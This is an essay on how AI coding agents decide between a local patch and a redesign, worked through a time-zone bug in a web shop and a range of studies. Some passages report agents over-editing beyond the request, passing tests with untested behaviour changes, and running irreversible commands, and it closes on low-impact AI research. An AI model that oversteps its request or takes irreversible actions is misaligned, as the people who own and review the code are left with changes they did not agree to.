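# How coding and research agents should decide between patching and re-architecting

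## The choice between a patch and a redesign

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by using tools to read files, edit them and run commands over many steps, often without a person watching. People who report a fault usually describe what went wrong but not how much of the program should change. The agent can choose a patch, a local change that fixes the reported problem and leaves the surrounding structure as it was, or a redesign (also called re-architecting), which changes a structure that several parts of the program depend on. Research agents, which plan and run experiments in much the same way, similarly have to decide whether to adjust or replace a method that gives poor results.

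Engineers faced this choice long before AI, though they often had too little time to consider it. *Every bug report is now a patch-or-redesign decision* (2026), by a software engineer, argues that engineers got into the habit of making the smallest fix because reading a subsystem could take a day, while typing the correction took minutes. An agent can read the same subsystem in minutes, but deciding what to do with that knowledge and reviewing the result still take a lot of effort.

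### A wrong delivery date

Suppose a web shop shows an order's delivery date on six pages: the order history, parcel tracking, the invoice, the warranty page, the customer-service screen and the returns page. The shop records delivery times in UTC, and all six pages get the date from one shared function that doesn't convert the time to the customer's time zone. A parcel that arrives in Los Angeles at 8 p.m. on 3 March is recorded as delivered at 4 a.m. on 4 March, so the pages show 4 March. A customer notices the error on the returns page, and an employee tells the agent that the returns page shows the wrong delivery date.

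Faults like this are common. *It's About Time*, a study of 151 date and time bugs in open-source Python projects, found that time-zone mistakes were the largest contributing factor and that most bugs needed only a few simple lines in a single function to fix.

The patch corrects the date on the returns page alone. Programmers would show it as a diff, a listing in which a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign an added one:

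```diff
- date = delivery_date(order.delivered_at)
+ date = delivery_date(to_local(order.delivered_at, customer.time_zone))
```

The redesign changes the shared function so that it requires a time zone, and then changes all six pages to supply one.

Line count is a poor guide to whether a change is a patch or a redesign. The correction inside the shared function might also take two lines, but it would still be a redesign because six pages rely on the result. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance problems that coding agents fixed, uses a comparable distinction. Its functional-level fixes change at most one production file, while its architectural-level fixes include changing an interface together with its callers, adding a helper that several places use, and repeating the same change at several sites. In the shop, that last kind of fix would mean pasting the conversion into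 all six pages, which would correct their dates but leave the shared function faulty for any new page that calls it.

Refactoring is narrower than redesign because it restructures code without changing what the code does. If the agent added an optional time-zone setting to the shared function but no page used it yet, that would be refactoring, since every customer would still see the same dates.

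### How an agent works

The model inside an agent only produces text. The software around it, the harness, gives it tools, permissions and instructions. When the employee types the complaint, the harness adds a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the product), notes about the project and often memories of earlier sessions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) points out that the user's message is only a small part of what the model receives. The model then outputs a request for a tool, such as a search of the code for the word "delivery". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model returns a final message.

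The model therefore receives instructions about scope, meaning which changes and actions a request covers, along with the request itself, and these instructions sometimes conflict. The sample instructions in OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* tell a coding agent to fix the root cause, "not just a symptom or a narrow slice", but also to avoid speculative changes. For the returns page, the root cause is the shared function, but changing five pages that nobody mentioned could well count as speculative. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* has a narrower sample instruction for models that tend to do too much: "A bug fix doesn't need surrounding code cleaned up." Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that the request itself sets the scope and that the model should not "quietly narrow, widen, or swap it".

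Fixed rules of this kind may matter less as models improve, and more of the decision now depends on the model's judgement. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had removed over 80% of the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

Other people see the agent's work as a diff. In most teams, the agent or the person running it opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the diff into the shared version of the program. In code review, a colleague then reads the diff and accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. The team also runs its test suite, a collection of small programs that check whether the code produces the expected results.

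### First steps

Some early work is useful whether the agent patches or redesigns. The agent should reproduce the bug, here by creating an order with an evening delivery in Los Angeles and opening the returns page. It should read the change history, which may show that a colleague repaired the function last week or left time zones out on purpose. Then it should trace the wrong date to its origin. A prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tells the agent to trigger the failure on demand, then follow the calls upstream to the line where the program's state first goes wrong, and name the cause before editing anything.

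Some evidence suggests that these steps help. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab gave agents 235 reports of bugs that had already been fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. GLM-5 and the Claude models, which usually began by trying to trigger the bug, left the code alone about half the time, while most other models did so less than 30% of the time. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 recorded runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. Agents that made their first edit later in a run tended to solve more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68). The stronger models in the sample also read more before editing, so the correlation alone cannot show how much the reading helped.

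An agent that has traced the wrong date to the shared function still has to decide where to correct it and how broad the fix should be. The remaining work depends on that decision.

For the patch, the agent writes a test that opens the returns page for the Los Angeles order and checks for 3 March. The test fails, the agent edits the returns page, and the test passes.

For the redesign, the agent lists every caller of the function before editing it, because it does not yet know what else would change. It then writes tests that record what each page currently shows, including wrong dates, so that any later difference is visible and somebody can decide whether it is right. Next, it plans to add the optional time-zone setting, switch one page at a time, and make the setting compulsory when the last page has moved. The list of callers may show that the accountants need invoices to carry the date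 in the shop's own time zone. Or the tracking page might contain an old workaround that subtracts a few hours, which would produce wrong dates once the function was fixed.

Anthropic's *best practices* for Claude Code recommends a separate planning phase when the approach is uncertain or the change affects several files. For other changes, it gives a rule of thumb: "If you could describe the diff in one sentence, skip the plan." The rule works well for a typo. In the delivery-date case, an agent can't apply it without already having chosen between the patch and the redesign, because only the patch can be described in one sentence.

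### Why a wrong start is costly

The agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied did not adapt their first steps to the task. Claude 3 Opus began editing at once on every task, and Claude 4 Sonnet in one harness waited until about the tenth step to edit, however large the repair. An agent that always starts the same way has in effect chosen its approach before seeing the problem. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may adapt better.

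Some of the harm from a wrong approach occurs during the session. Everything the agent reads and tries stays in the text the model works from. Failed approaches clutter that text, so Anthropic advises users to start afresh after two failed corrections. Claude Code can restore files to an earlier checkpoint, but this only undoes changes the agent made with its editing tools. If the agent ran a command that converted the shop's stored dates, rewinding would leave them converted.

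The larger problems come after the merge, when other work builds on the choice. Suppose the returns page has its patch and, a year later, someone also corrects the shared function. The returns page now subtracts the eight hours twice, and a parcel that arrived at seven in the morning on 3 March appears under 2 March. Engineers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that such shortcuts add to future changes. An unwanted redesign is just as hard to undo, because once colleagues have written new pages that use the new function, restoring the old one breaks those pages.

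*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this dependence on early decisions. An agent writes a program, then extends its own code to meet a series of new specifications that it cannot see in advance. In one task, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The tool handles only Python files at first, adds JavaScript and C++ at the second stage, and adds Go, Rust and Java at the fifth. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version has to rewrite much of it at the second stage and again at the fifth, which it could have avoided by starting with an extensible interface for reading different languages.

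Agents also reduce the effort lost to some mistakes. GitHub's *The cost of saying yes has changed* recommends using an agent's first patch as a probe, by having the agent produce a diff and then checking whether it stays within the expected files, is hard to test or forces a new product decision. This works well for discovering that a supposedly small change sprawls, but less well for revealing that a patch is too small, because the two-line diff for the returns page looks tidy and the other five pages don't appear in it. *Every bug report is now a patch-or-redesign decision* favors releasing the fix first and the redesign later as a separate series of changes, so that reviewers can read each one. In the shop, this corrects the returns page today, but whoever does the redesign has to remember to remove the patch.

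### Why passing tests cannot show the scope

The patched shop and the redesigned shop can both pass the test suite, so passing doesn't show which scope the person wanted. Someone could add tests that expect the local date on all six pages, and the patch would then fail, but they would first have to decide that the request covers all six.

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) took a function with a mistake in one line and confirmed that a one-line correction passes all five of its tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and other processing that no test requires, and its version also passed all five.

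Tests can also accept incomplete patches. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) compares samples of 50 passing patches with the developers' own repairs, and reports that seven missed part of what the developers intended. A test suite also can't protect a rule that nobody has written down. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes how a patch can follow the prompt and the local style, pass every test and still break a rule that only a specialist knows. The accountants' requirement for invoices would be such a rule. A redesign that switched the invoice to the customer's time zone could pass the whole suite and still break it at the end of the tax year.

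### Two opposite errors and four views

Zhu and colleagues call a repair over-editing when it works but changes more code than the minimal fix requires. They find over-editing widespread among leading models. Their study excludes architectural refactoring because broad rewrites are intentional there, so a redesign that the employee asked for is not over-editing. Examples of over-editing would be adding new input checks to the returns page while correcting its date, or changing all six pages when the employee wanted only one changed.

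Under-scoping is the opposite error, in which the agent fixes one symptom when the request, properly read, covers the shared cause. If the employee had written that customers keep seeing wrong delivery dates, correcting only the returns page would under-scope. Mehtiyev and Assunção found a related failure in 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, although each needed at most ten changed lines in a single file. They traced the failure to architectural judgement in ten of the tasks. Typically, the best agent found the right file but corrected a symptom, and its own tests passed. They picked these tasks because every agent had failed, so the ten out of 12 doesn't measure how common the error is. A shallow fix is not always small. In one case, from the plotting library Matplotlib, a figure's resolution doubled each time a user saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The developers changed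 three lines in the code that saves figures, while the agent edited four files in the code that displays them.

An agent can make both errors at once, for example by rewriting half the returns page while leaving the invoice wrong. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, lists failure types that include fixes that leave equivalent code paths broken and patches that mix in unrelated edits.

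Researchers, engineers and AI companies have proposed four main views of how an agent should choose. The view most cautious about changing code is that the agent should make the smallest change that works, so it corrects the returns page and at most mentions the other five. Advocates of redesign reply that the agent should change the structure when the structure causes the fault, which here means changing the shared function. A third view, which draws on AI safety research, is that the consequences of a change matter more than the size of the diff, so the agent should keep its effects small and recoverable. The fourth is that the agent should infer what the employee wants from the request and its context, and ask when, in the words of Anthropic's guide, "different readings would lead to materially different work".

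## The case for the smallest change that works

Zhu and colleagues argue that, in code maintenance, a small patch spares the reviewer work, keeps needless edits out of the diff, "preserves implicit design choices, and lowers the risk of regressions outside existing tests". A regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work. Consent matters too, since an employee who reports a wrong date on one page hasn't agreed to changes on five others.

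People who hold this view needn't oppose large changes. They put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an extra edit.

### The reviewer's work

Reviewers have to work out what each line does before they can responsibly approve it, and they usually know less about the change than its author. A colleague has to understand six pages and what each one is for to approve the redesign, but only the returns page to approve the patch.

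*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) examines code review at Google, using logs of about 9 million reviewed changes from 2014 to 2016, interviews with 12 employees and a survey of 44. The median change modified 24 lines. The median wait for a first response was less than an hour for small changes and about five hours for very large ones. The average number of comments rose with the size of the change to a peak of 12.5 at around 1,250 lines, which is only one comment per hundred lines. These figures are correlations from one company that urges its developers to keep changes small, and large changes may wait longer because they do harder things. Very small changes also caused dissatisfaction, as some of the least satisfied survey answers concerned reviews of a single word or two lines.

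Merge speed is a weak argument for small patches, and a quick first response doesn't guarantee a quick merge. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) reports no relation between a GitHub pull request's size and its time to merge, and reports the same result for 401,790 reviews from two other platforms.

Small patches were accepted more often than large ones in two open-source projects. *Small Patches Get In!* (Weißgerber, Neu and Diehl, 2008) collected patches emailed to the projects, 196 for the audio tool FLAC and 1,628 for the file system OpenAFS, and searched later versions of the code for them. Each project accepted about 40%. In FLAC, patches of at most four lines made up about two-thirds of submissions and 78% of acceptances, while patches of more than 15 lines made up 16% of submissions and 3.6% of acceptances. So FLAC accepted roughly half of the small patches and a tenth of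 the large ones. OpenAFS showed the same trend. Size did not clearly affect how long acceptance took in either project.

This is again a correlation, and the method may exaggerate it. Weißgerber and colleagues counted a patch as accepted only if a single later revision of the file included all its additions and deletions, so a long patch counted as rejected if a maintainer took it but rewrote one line. Two people had also sent the OpenAFS list about 200 patches, nearly all of which belonged to the Linux kernel, so OpenAFS could not have accepted them.

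Comparing repairs to the same function gives better evidence about the reviewer's effort. Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of working repairs, each pair for the same faulty function, without revealing where the repairs came from. When a majority of the developers agreed, they found the repair with fewer excess edits easier to review 94.8% of the time. The functions averaged about ten lines, so the result may not apply to a change that spans six pages.

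### Decisions that nobody wrote down

Code often looks wrong to a newcomer because nobody wrote down the reason for it, as with the accountants' rule about the time zone on invoices. An agent that only patches the returns page can't break that rule, even if it never learns the rule exists. An agent that redesigns the function has to discover the rule first. This is a strong argument for caution about code the agent doesn't understand, although Zhu and colleagues assert the benefit without measuring it.

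An agent can look for such decisions in the change history, which is more useful when each change has one purpose. In *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (2013), Herzig and Zeller examined more than 7,000 changes in five open-source Java projects for tangling, which happens when a developer submits separate pieces of work as one change. Between 7% and 20% of bug fixes were tangled, depending on the project. These are lower bounds because most changes were too unclear to classify. They then separated the tangled changes with an algorithm and recounted the bugs in each file. On average, the original count had been wrong for at least 16.6% of source files.

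They measured damage to research that uses the history, and they write that tangled changes "do not cause trouble in development". They would even count renaming a misleading method as part of fixing the bug that the name caused. But the damage could spread to development once agents read the history before each repair. If somebody corrects the returns page and tidies the invoice page in one change labelled "fix delivery date", a later agent may conclude that the invoice had a date bug too.

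Human developers also change more than they need to. Herzig and Zeller cite work by Dallmeier, who reduced the bug fixes in two open-source projects to the changes needed to make the tests pass. On average, only half of the changed statements contributed to the fix.

### Regressions where tests do not look

A test suite checks only some of what a program does, so every extra edit may change behaviour that no test covers. In Public Object's *Code Changes Should Be Small or Mechanical* (2023), a software developer admits to making mistakes when refactoring and calls tracing an unexpected change in behaviour through a large pull request "difficult and stressful".

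Agents' extra edits usually change what the program does. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) removed blocks of code one at a time from agents' successful patches. Of the blocks that weren't needed to pass the tests, 89% changed the program's behavior, for example by suppressing an error on nearby inputs. Some of those changes may have been improvements, but a reviewer couldn't tell which from the tests.

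Goel and colleagues also write that the size of a change predicts defects, but the well-known Windows study they cite supports a narrower claim. That study, Nagappan and Ball's *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (2005), compared Windows Server 2003 with its first service pack across 2,465 compiled components and about 45 million lines of code. Churn is the amount of code developers add, change or delete over a period. Nagappan and Ball calculated several measures of churn for each component and correlated them with defects per thousand lines. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a churn measure and defect density put the components in exactly the same order.

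| Measure of churn in a component | Rank correlation with defect density |
|---|---|
| Share of lines added or changed | 0.883 |
| Share of files changed | 0.868 |
| Share of lines deleted | 0.798 |
| Lines worked on per change | 0.262 |

The last measure comes closest to the size of a single patch, and it had the weakest correlation of the eight tested. Absolute measures, such as the number of changed lines, together explained about 5% of the variation in defect density, while the relative measures explained 81%. So the components that developers had largely rewritten had the most defects, and the size of the typical change mattered much less.

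Even the high figures don't show that rewriting causes defects. A faulty component needs more repairs, and repairs count as churn. Defects per thousand lines and the share of changed lines are also both divided by the component's length, which can itself produce some correlation. The data come from one very large system. The study gives the shop a reason to be wary of rewriting most of a component, but it doesn't help much in choosing between correcting one page and correcting six, since either change would touch a tiny share of the code.

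### What the owner agreed to

A larger change also takes a decision away from the people who will maintain the code. Google's *Small CLs*, part of its public engineering guide, allows reviewers to reject a changelist (CL, one submitted change) solely because it is too large. An author who can't split one up should "get consent from your reviewers in advance". By Google's rough standard, 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 is usually too large, and 200 lines might be fine in one file but not across 50.

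AI labs give similar advice for agents. If people want its models to do more than a task strictly requires, Anthropic tells them to "explicitly request it". Anthropic's *Anti-Overengineering Prompt* from the time of Claude Opus 4.5, as reproduced in a third-party prompt library, limits the model to changes that are "directly requested or clearly necessary". OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* for GPT-6.2 leaves more to the developer, who should specify "how narrowly to scope a change" and describe any behaviour that existing callers rely on.

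Contribution rules for human developers restrict what goes into one change more than they restrict the total amount of work. Chromium, the open-source browser project, asks contributors to submit refactoring and behaviour changes separately. A reviewer can then quickly check that the refactoring leaves behaviour alone, and if the behaviour change causes trouble, the team can withdraw it without losing the refactoring. According to a Google tip sheet, some refactorings must edit dozens of files at once, for instance when the type of an argument in a widely used function changes, but they can still be focused. Making the time zone compulsory in the shop's shared function would be one such change. These rules would allow the redesign, but as a separate piece of work that somebody has agreed to review.

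### When a small diff copies a rule

The main objection is that a small diff can duplicate a rule that belongs in one place. Suppose complaints about the other pages arrive one at a time, and an agent fixes each with the smallest change that works. Each diff looks tidy in review, but the shop ends up with a copy of the time-zone rule on every page that needed it.

A preference for concise patches doesn't determine where to make the change. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) trained a model to shorten other models' patches and listed faults that inflate a patch. The list includes refactoring at several sites "where a local change at the call site would suffice", which counts against redesign, and repairing the callers when the root cause lies upstream, which counts against patching. To apply either criterion, an agent would first have to decide whether a local change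 suffices.

For an agent, how much behaviour changes outside the reported problem is a more useful measure of a change's size than line count. Google warns authors that smallness means focus and is not "a simplistic function on line count".

The usual reply to the objection is that the agent should make the small fix and report the larger problem separately. In *Shrinking your code review*, Gaynor similarly advises developers to split out anything they notice while fixing a bug that belongs in its own patch, but not to obsess about it. An agent working on the shop would correct the returns page and leave a note such as: "Five other pages take their date from the same function and probably show the same error. I haven't changed them, because invoices may need the shop's own time zone. Whoever corrects the function should remove the conversion I added to the returns page."

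This handles most of the example well. The customer sees the right date today, the invoices stay as the accountants need them, and the employee learns of a problem that the complaint didn't mention. The last sentence of the note is the weak point, because a colleague who hasn't read it could correct the function and cause the double conversion.

The agent's own test would miss this. It uses a parcel that arrived at 8 p.m. on 3 March, and subtracting another eight hours gives noon the same day, so the page still shows 3 March and the test passes. A test with a parcel that arrived at 7 a.m. on 3 March would fail, because the page would show 2 March. An agent that knowingly leaves a workaround in place should add a test that fails when the workaround becomes harmful.

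A variant of the practice avoids the workaround. Google suggests that authors consider preparing for a large change with one that only refactors. In the shop, that would be the optional time-zone setting in the shared function, which the agent could then use on the returns page alone:

```diff
- date = delivery_date(order.delivered_at)
+ date = delivery_date(order.delivered_at, time_zone=customer.time_zone)
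```

The conversion now exists in one place, and the other pages can adopt it one by one. But the agent edits a function that nobody mentioned, and the reviewer has to confirm that the five other pages behave as before. This still seems the better version of the practice here, because the extra edit is only a few lines and removes the risk of a double conversion, though a strict supporter of the smallest change would refuse it.

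Either way, the note has to reach somebody who can act on it. If an agent works overnight and puts the warning at the end of a long final message, the employee may never see it. The employee is more likely to see a ticket in the team's issue tracker that lists the five pages and the open question about invoices. A note also can't replace work the employee has already requested, so listing the other pages isn't enough if the complaint covered them too.

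## The case for redesigning when the structure is at fault

Even if an agent patches the returns page cleanly and leaves a clear note about the other five pages, the shop still has a function that gives wrong dates. Supporters of redesign argue that anyone who later works with delivery dates will have to rediscover the function's behaviour and work around it. They think the agent should ask what in the design allowed the fault, and change that if it is likely to cause more trouble.

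### Debt and aging

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of debt in a 1992 report on WyCash, a large financial program. *An Analysis of Technical Debt Management Through Resources Allocation Policies* (2016) recounts his view that a little debt could help a team work faster, but only if the programmers soon repaid it by rewriting the code. The principal is the work needed to fix the structure, and the interest is the extra work that each later change takes until someone fixes it.

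The WyCash programmers wrote code that matched their understanding at the time, but as they learned more about the problem, the mismatch slowed them down until they reorganised the program. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham calls this debt and objects to the common use of "technical debt" for sloppy code that people intend to clean up later. The shop could also have got into debt without writing sloppy code. If it began by selling only in Iceland, which keeps UTC all year, its date function was correct until the first parcel went to Los Angeles.

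*Software Aging* (Parnas, 1994) uses the term "ignorant surgery" for changes made by people who don't know the program's design. The original designer usually had a simple concept in mind. Each change that ignores the concept adds an exception, so later maintainers have to know both the rules and the exceptions, and eventually nobody understands the program. Parnas mentions early systems in which each corrected error introduced, on average, more than one new error. In the shop, the rule would be that the function gives UTC dates, and the exceptions would be the returns page, any page with an old workaround, and the next page patched after a customer complaint.

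Parnas proposes a milder remedy than a rewrite. He says maintainers should restore some structure whenever they change the program, and confine each decision that is likely to change to one module. The talk draws on experience and reports no measurements. Its warning against ignorant surgery also applies to redesigns, since an agent that restructures the date function without learning why invoices differ makes the same mistake on a larger scale.

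### Making the change easy first

When a change is hard, the programmer Kent Beck advises people to first "make the change easy", which he warns may be hard, and "then make the easy change". Programmers call the first step preparatory refactoring. Beck (2025) notes in *Tidy First Example* that readers like the idea of making only easy changes, but that examples are hard to find.

*An example of preparatory refactoring* (Fowler, 2015) demonstrates the technique on a small program that highlights code in articles. The program could highlight a single line, and Fowler wanted it to highlight a range of lines. He wrote a test for the new feature, watched it fail and set it aside. He then added a function where the feature would go, which at first just returned its input unchanged. Next, he made this function split the text at the start of the range and rejoin the pieces, so the output stayed the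 same. Inserting the tag that starts the highlighting was then a trivial edit.

Adding the optional time-zone setting to the shop's shared function is also a preparatory refactoring. A person may have to ask the agent for this step, though. ezyang reports in *Preparatory Refactoring* that models at the time of writing tried to do everything at once unless they were given a plan that split the work this way.

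Preparatory refactoring ties the restructuring to a change that somebody wants now. This protects an agent from the common redesign mistake of preparing the program for needs that never arise.

### What agents change

Engineers who accepted the case for redesigning often still patched, because restructuring took too long. *Every bug report is now a patch-or-redesign decision* illustrates how agents change this by reading code quickly. Its example is one day's work on its author's own tool, which turns a daily plan file into a page of tasks, decisions and message drafts.

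The first bug was a stale page, which the author patched by telling the browser not to store old copies. Then some drafts went missing. The author attributed this to the tool's assumption that drafts have a fixed place, since a language model writes the plan files and puts drafts wherever they fit the text. Instead of patching the tool to check one more heading, the author made it search the whole document. For similar reasons, the author redesigned the parser, which interprets the file, and the share of section headings it could classify rose from about 85% to 94.4%. The author published 13 releases that day, including two that fixed regressions.

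This setting favours redesign because the author owned the code, used the tool all day and could report a regression within minutes. The essay recommends only a patch in several other settings, such as when another team owns the code, reviewers have no time for more, or the redesign can't be tested properly.

The developer Simon Willison argues in *AI should help us produce better code* that much technical debt consists of "changes that are simple but time-consuming", such as renaming a badly named concept everywhere or correcting an interface that dozens of places use. Willison gives such jobs to an agent in the background, reads the resulting pull request and throws it away if it is bad. Because this takes developers little time, Willison thinks they can take "a zero tolerance attitude" even to minor flaws. Updating six pages to supply a time zone is less simple than these jobs because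 of the question about invoices.

Others doubt that understanding has become easier to acquire. In *Programming Deflation*, Beck expects understanding and judgement to become scarce once code is abundant. Both claims can be true, because an agent can read the code quickly, but the colleague who has to answer questions about the invoices next year learns nothing from that until they read what the agent found.

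### When a redesign pays

A team should repay a technical debt when the principal is lower than the total interest, according to a rule that *Identification and Measurement of Technical Debt Requirements in Software Development* (2021), a review of the research, attributes to Seaman and colleagues. Since nobody knows how long a program will last, teams usually add up the interest to a chosen future date.

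In a hypothetical example, a patch takes one hour and adds two hours to each later change to the same code, compared with an ideal structure. A redesign takes 20 hours and adds half an hour to each later change, because the new structure isn't perfect either. After *n* later changes, the patch accounts for 1 + 2*n* hours in total and the redesign for 20 + 0.5*n*. The totals are equal when *n* is about 12.7, so the redesign takes less time overall from the 13th later change.

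| Illustrative case | Cost of the redesign | Redesign is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer does it by hand | 20 hours | 13th later change |
| An agent does it | 5 hours | 3rd later change |
| An agent does it and a person reviews it for 6 hours | 11 hours | 7th later change |
| As above, but agents also make the patch and the extra work on later changes four times cheaper | 11 hours | 29th later change |

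In the third case, the review takes longer than the agent's own work, so a much faster agent would not make the redesign break even much sooner. Even if the redesign took the agent no time, the six hours of review would still delay the break-even point to the fourth change.

The last case is a problem for the argument that agents make redesign more worthwhile. An agent that restructures code quickly may also work quickly in badly structured code, so the redesign takes less time but also saves less. If agents cut every figure in the first case to a quarter, the redesign would still save time overall only from the 13th change. Adding six hours of human review delays that to the 29th. So agents strengthen the case for redesign only if they cut the time it takes by a larger factor than they cut the extra time the old structure adds to each change. Benchmarks such as SlopCodeBench are beginning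 to show how much bad structure slows agents down.

### What the sum leaves out

The largest uncertainty is how many later changes there will be. Fowler (2019), in *Technical Debt*, works through a similar calculation but warns that nobody can measure the effort involved objectively and that estimates of it are poor. Fowler therefore recommends cleaning up a little with each new feature. Most of the cleaning then happens in the code that people change most, and ugly but stable code can stay as it is. This is more selective than Willison's zero tolerance, and it still seems right when each cleanup needs a reviewer.

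The advice to leave stable code alone assumes that the code works. The shop's warranty page may go years without an edit, and so take no extra developer time, while showing customers wrong dates the whole time. In such a case, an estimate that counts only programming hours undervalues the redesign.

*Strategic Technical Debt* (2026) models young companies that may discard their early code before repaying its technical debt. If the debt carries no interest, waiting is never worse than repaying now, because the company may never have to repay. If it does carry interest, repaying now is worthwhile only when the expected interest exceeds the expected saving from waiting.

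Suppose the shop in the invented example has a 60% chance of keeping its six pages and a 40% chance of buying a ready-made system next year. Patching now and redesigning later if necessary takes one hour plus, on average, 12 hours of redesign (60% of 20). That is seven hours less than redesigning now, but each change in the meantime takes an extra hour and a half. Redesigning now therefore saves time only if the shop expects at least five changes before it decides. If an agent did the redesign in five hours and nobody reviewed it, one change would be enough.

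The redesign may also break something. A one-in-ten chance of a fault that takes 20 hours to repair adds two hours on average, which moves the break-even point in the third case from the seventh change to the ninth. But an average is a poor guide to rare, serious failures, such as a year of invoices with the wrong tax dates.

Finally, the sum doesn't show how the hours are divided among people. The person who starts the agent may spend ten minutes on the redesign while a colleague spends six hours reviewing it. *Every bug report is now a patch-or-redesign decision* warns that if another team owns the code, the redesign becomes that team's "maintenance burden and their pager".

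### Full rewrites and staged replacement

The classic objection to large redesigns is about rewriting a whole program from scratch. Spolsky (2000), in *Things You Should Never Do, Part I*, blames such a rewrite for the decline of the web browser Netscape, which went almost three years without a major release while it lost users. Spolsky argues that programmers think old code is a mess because code is harder to read than to write. A function that displays a window may run to two pages because it contains years of bug fixes, such as those for computers low on memory or users who remove a floppy disk too early, and a rewrite throws away the knowledge in those fixes.

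Spolsky did not object to redesign as such. On a project called Juno, the team spent several months moving code around and tidying the interfaces between modules, without discarding working code. Changing the shop's date function would be a small redesign of the same kind.

In 2026, agents completely rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, because its developers kept having to fix memory errors, such as the program using memory it had already released. Sumner (2026) writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the team could have kept fixing such bugs "one-off in perpetuity". Instead, up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of these errors. The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year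 to do it by hand, and says the team would never have done so. Anthropic owns Bun and sells Claude, so Sumner has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

Bun's case doesn't refute Spolsky, because the agents kept the old architecture and translated the old bug fixes with the rest of the code. They could also test the new version with Bun's existing test suite, which has more than a million checks. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz lists a very strong test suite and an engineer who knows the code very well among the conditions for repeating this. The case shows that agents can make a huge structural change practical under those conditions, but it is weaker evidence that they can devise a better architecture.

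Other people bore some of the burden of the rewrite. The team merged the Rust version in May, and Bun (2026) announced the first stable release on 20 August. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, notes that the $165,000 doesn't seem to include the servers that ran the tests, and that open pull requests from the project's bot rose from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days of July. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, complains as a user about repeatedly missed release dates. The Russian-language report *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026) mentions 19 known regressions, which the developers say they have fixed. The release also contained many new features, so the rewrite may not explain the whole delay.

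In the staged replacement that *Strangler Fig* (Fowler, 2024) describes, developers find or create places where they can split the system, replace one component, put it to use and then move on to the next. The old and new parts have to work together in the meantime, which requires temporary code. Sumner chose to translate Bun all at once because developers can only hope that somebody eventually deletes such code. Fowler thinks the lower risk and earlier benefits of staged replacement justify writing it.

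Ladybird, another browser project, used agents for a staged replacement. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes translating part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ into Rust with hundreds of small prompts. The work produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks, and Kling estimates it would have taken several months by hand. The old and new versions ran side by side while Kling browsed the web, and their output had to be byte-for-byte identical. They also matched on more than 65,000 tests. Ladybird (2026) then switched the new version on by default, while the rest of the engine continued to be developed in C++.

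A staged replacement can stall halfway. Willison (2026) describes how teams launch a new system for a few functions, lose their company's support and end up maintaining two systems instead of one. Willison would rather add tests to the old system and then try targeted refactoring. Agents may make stalling less likely by finishing the tedious last part of a migration, if someone still wants it finished.

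Ladybird could require identical output because nobody wanted the engine to behave differently. The shop wants some dates to change, so its agent would need to check the differences. It could run the old and new date functions on every order for a week, keep showing the old dates, and log each disagreement. The functions should give the same date for a parcel that arrived in Los Angeles at noon, but different dates for one that arrived at 8 p.m. The log would also show which invoice dates were about to change, so the accountants could object before any customer received a wrong invoice.

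## The case for keeping effects small and recoverable

Running the old and new date functions side by side lets the shop abandon a redesign before any customer has seen a changed date. Some much smaller changes can't be backed out this way. Suppose an agent leaves the code alone and runs one database command that overwrites every stored delivery time with the customer's local time. All six pages now show local dates, and there is no diff to review. But the courier matches parcels by UTC time, so its records no longer agree with the shop's. Nobody can reliably recover the old times, because some customers have moved to another time zone since their parcel arrived, and one local hour occurs twice where clocks go back in autumn.

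AI safety researchers worried about this kind of damage before language models could edit software. They wanted an AI system to avoid it while pursuing a goal, without needing a list of everything it must leave alone, so they tried to measure how much its actions change the world or what remains possible afterwards. On this view, an agent can try a large edit that is easy to undo, but it should hesitate before running a one-line command that can't be reversed.

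### Defining a small effect

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had far more powerful systems in mind than coding agents. Such a system might filter spam by shutting down the internet, which would achieve its goal perfectly. They proposed subtracting a penalty from the goal:

```text
U = u − μR
```

The AI maximises *U* = *u* − μ*R*, where *u* scores how well it achieves its goal, *R* measures its impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. Because *u* is capped and *R* is not, no success can make up for an enormous impact.

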